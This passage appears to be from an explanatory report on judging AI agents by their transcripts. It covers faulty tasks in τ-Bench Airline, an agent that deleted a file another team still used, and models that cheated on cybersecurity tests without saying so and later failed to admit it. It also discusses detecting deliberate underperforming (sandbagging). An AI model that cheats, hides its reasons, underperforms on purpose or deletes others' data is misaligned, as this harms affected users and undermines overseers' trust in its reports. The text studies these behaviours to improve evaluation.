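Transcripts can also show that an agent deserved a better score. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service representative and another language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a written company policy. The usual score is the share of tasks an agent would complete correctly in all five attempts.

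The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They gave automated judges the transcript and the official answer, without the grade, and asked whether the agent should have passed. People then checked each task. They found faults in 25 of the 50:

- In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow.
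- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents had averaged only about 1.6% on those tasks. The evidence that the tasks were faulty is the specific faults that people confirmed, many of which an earlier team had found independently. The higher score alone doesn't show this, because removing the hardest half of any test would raise its scores.

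Scaffolds can be faulty too. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team found a major bug in one through automated transcript analysis, but only after finishing its evaluations, and removed that scaffold's results.

A correct final result can also hide a harmful step. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Anyone who checked only the free space would have counted this as a success.

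Two agents with similar scores can also carry different risks. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 of the sound airline tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and counted how often each agent granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored roughly the same on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo granted these about four times as often. The difference would matter to an airline choosing between them if its customers argue more than the simulated ones.

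People use tests to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters how the agent passed. An agent that passed by reading the answer file will have no such file at work. The method can matter less for a finished piece of work, since a customer may not care how an agent found a working fix, as long as it did no damage.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Most language-model agents write out some reasoning before they act, unlike the driving policies and game-playing networks in the earlier examples. This reasoning is **faithful** if it reflects what actually led to the action, but it can leave out a cause or give a false one, so it may not explain why the agent acted.

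AISI's results suggest that omissions are common. When models cheated, their reasoning often didn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

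These results show that written reasoning is incomplete, but they don't measure how often the stated reasons are false. AISI looked for mentions of cheating but did not vary the suspected causes of an action to see which ones affected it. The results also come from cybersecurity tests, and models may write more or less about their choices on other tasks.

For a reviewer, an admission of cheating is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose 20% of runs involve cheating, and the reasoning mentions it in 40% of those runs and in no others. Then a run that mentions cheating certainly involves it, while the absence of any mention only lowers the chance of cheating from 20% to 13%.

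An agent's reasoning helps detect some behaviours more than others. In METR's tests on MALT, access to the reasoning made little difference to detecting cheating, probably because the cheating was visible in the agent's code. The reasoning was far more useful for detecting **sandbagging**, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability and its final answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

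METR's sandbagging result may be too optimistic. The researchers found no natural cases of deliberate underperformance, so they instructed a model to underperform and then edited its reasoning to remove references to the instruction. The remaining text often included open statements of the plan, such as "I want to be a weaker model". A model that underperformed without instructions might not write such statements.

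An agent's reasoning can also reveal options it considered but didn't act on. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose and then answered honestly. Its answers would look the same as those of a model that had never considered doing badly, but an evaluator would want to investigate o3 further.

Reading transcripts can also help test designers decide how to fix a problem. If several agents write that an internet search is within the rules, the designers may need to state the rules more clearly. Clearer wording is less likely to help if the agents write that searching is forbidden and do it anyway.

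Reviewers can treat an agent's stated reason as a hypothesis about its policy and test it by changing the situation. If an agent writes that it skipped a check because time was short, they can give it more time and rerun the task, preferably several times, since a language model's actions vary from run to run. If the agent skips the check just as often, the shortage of time was probably not the reason.
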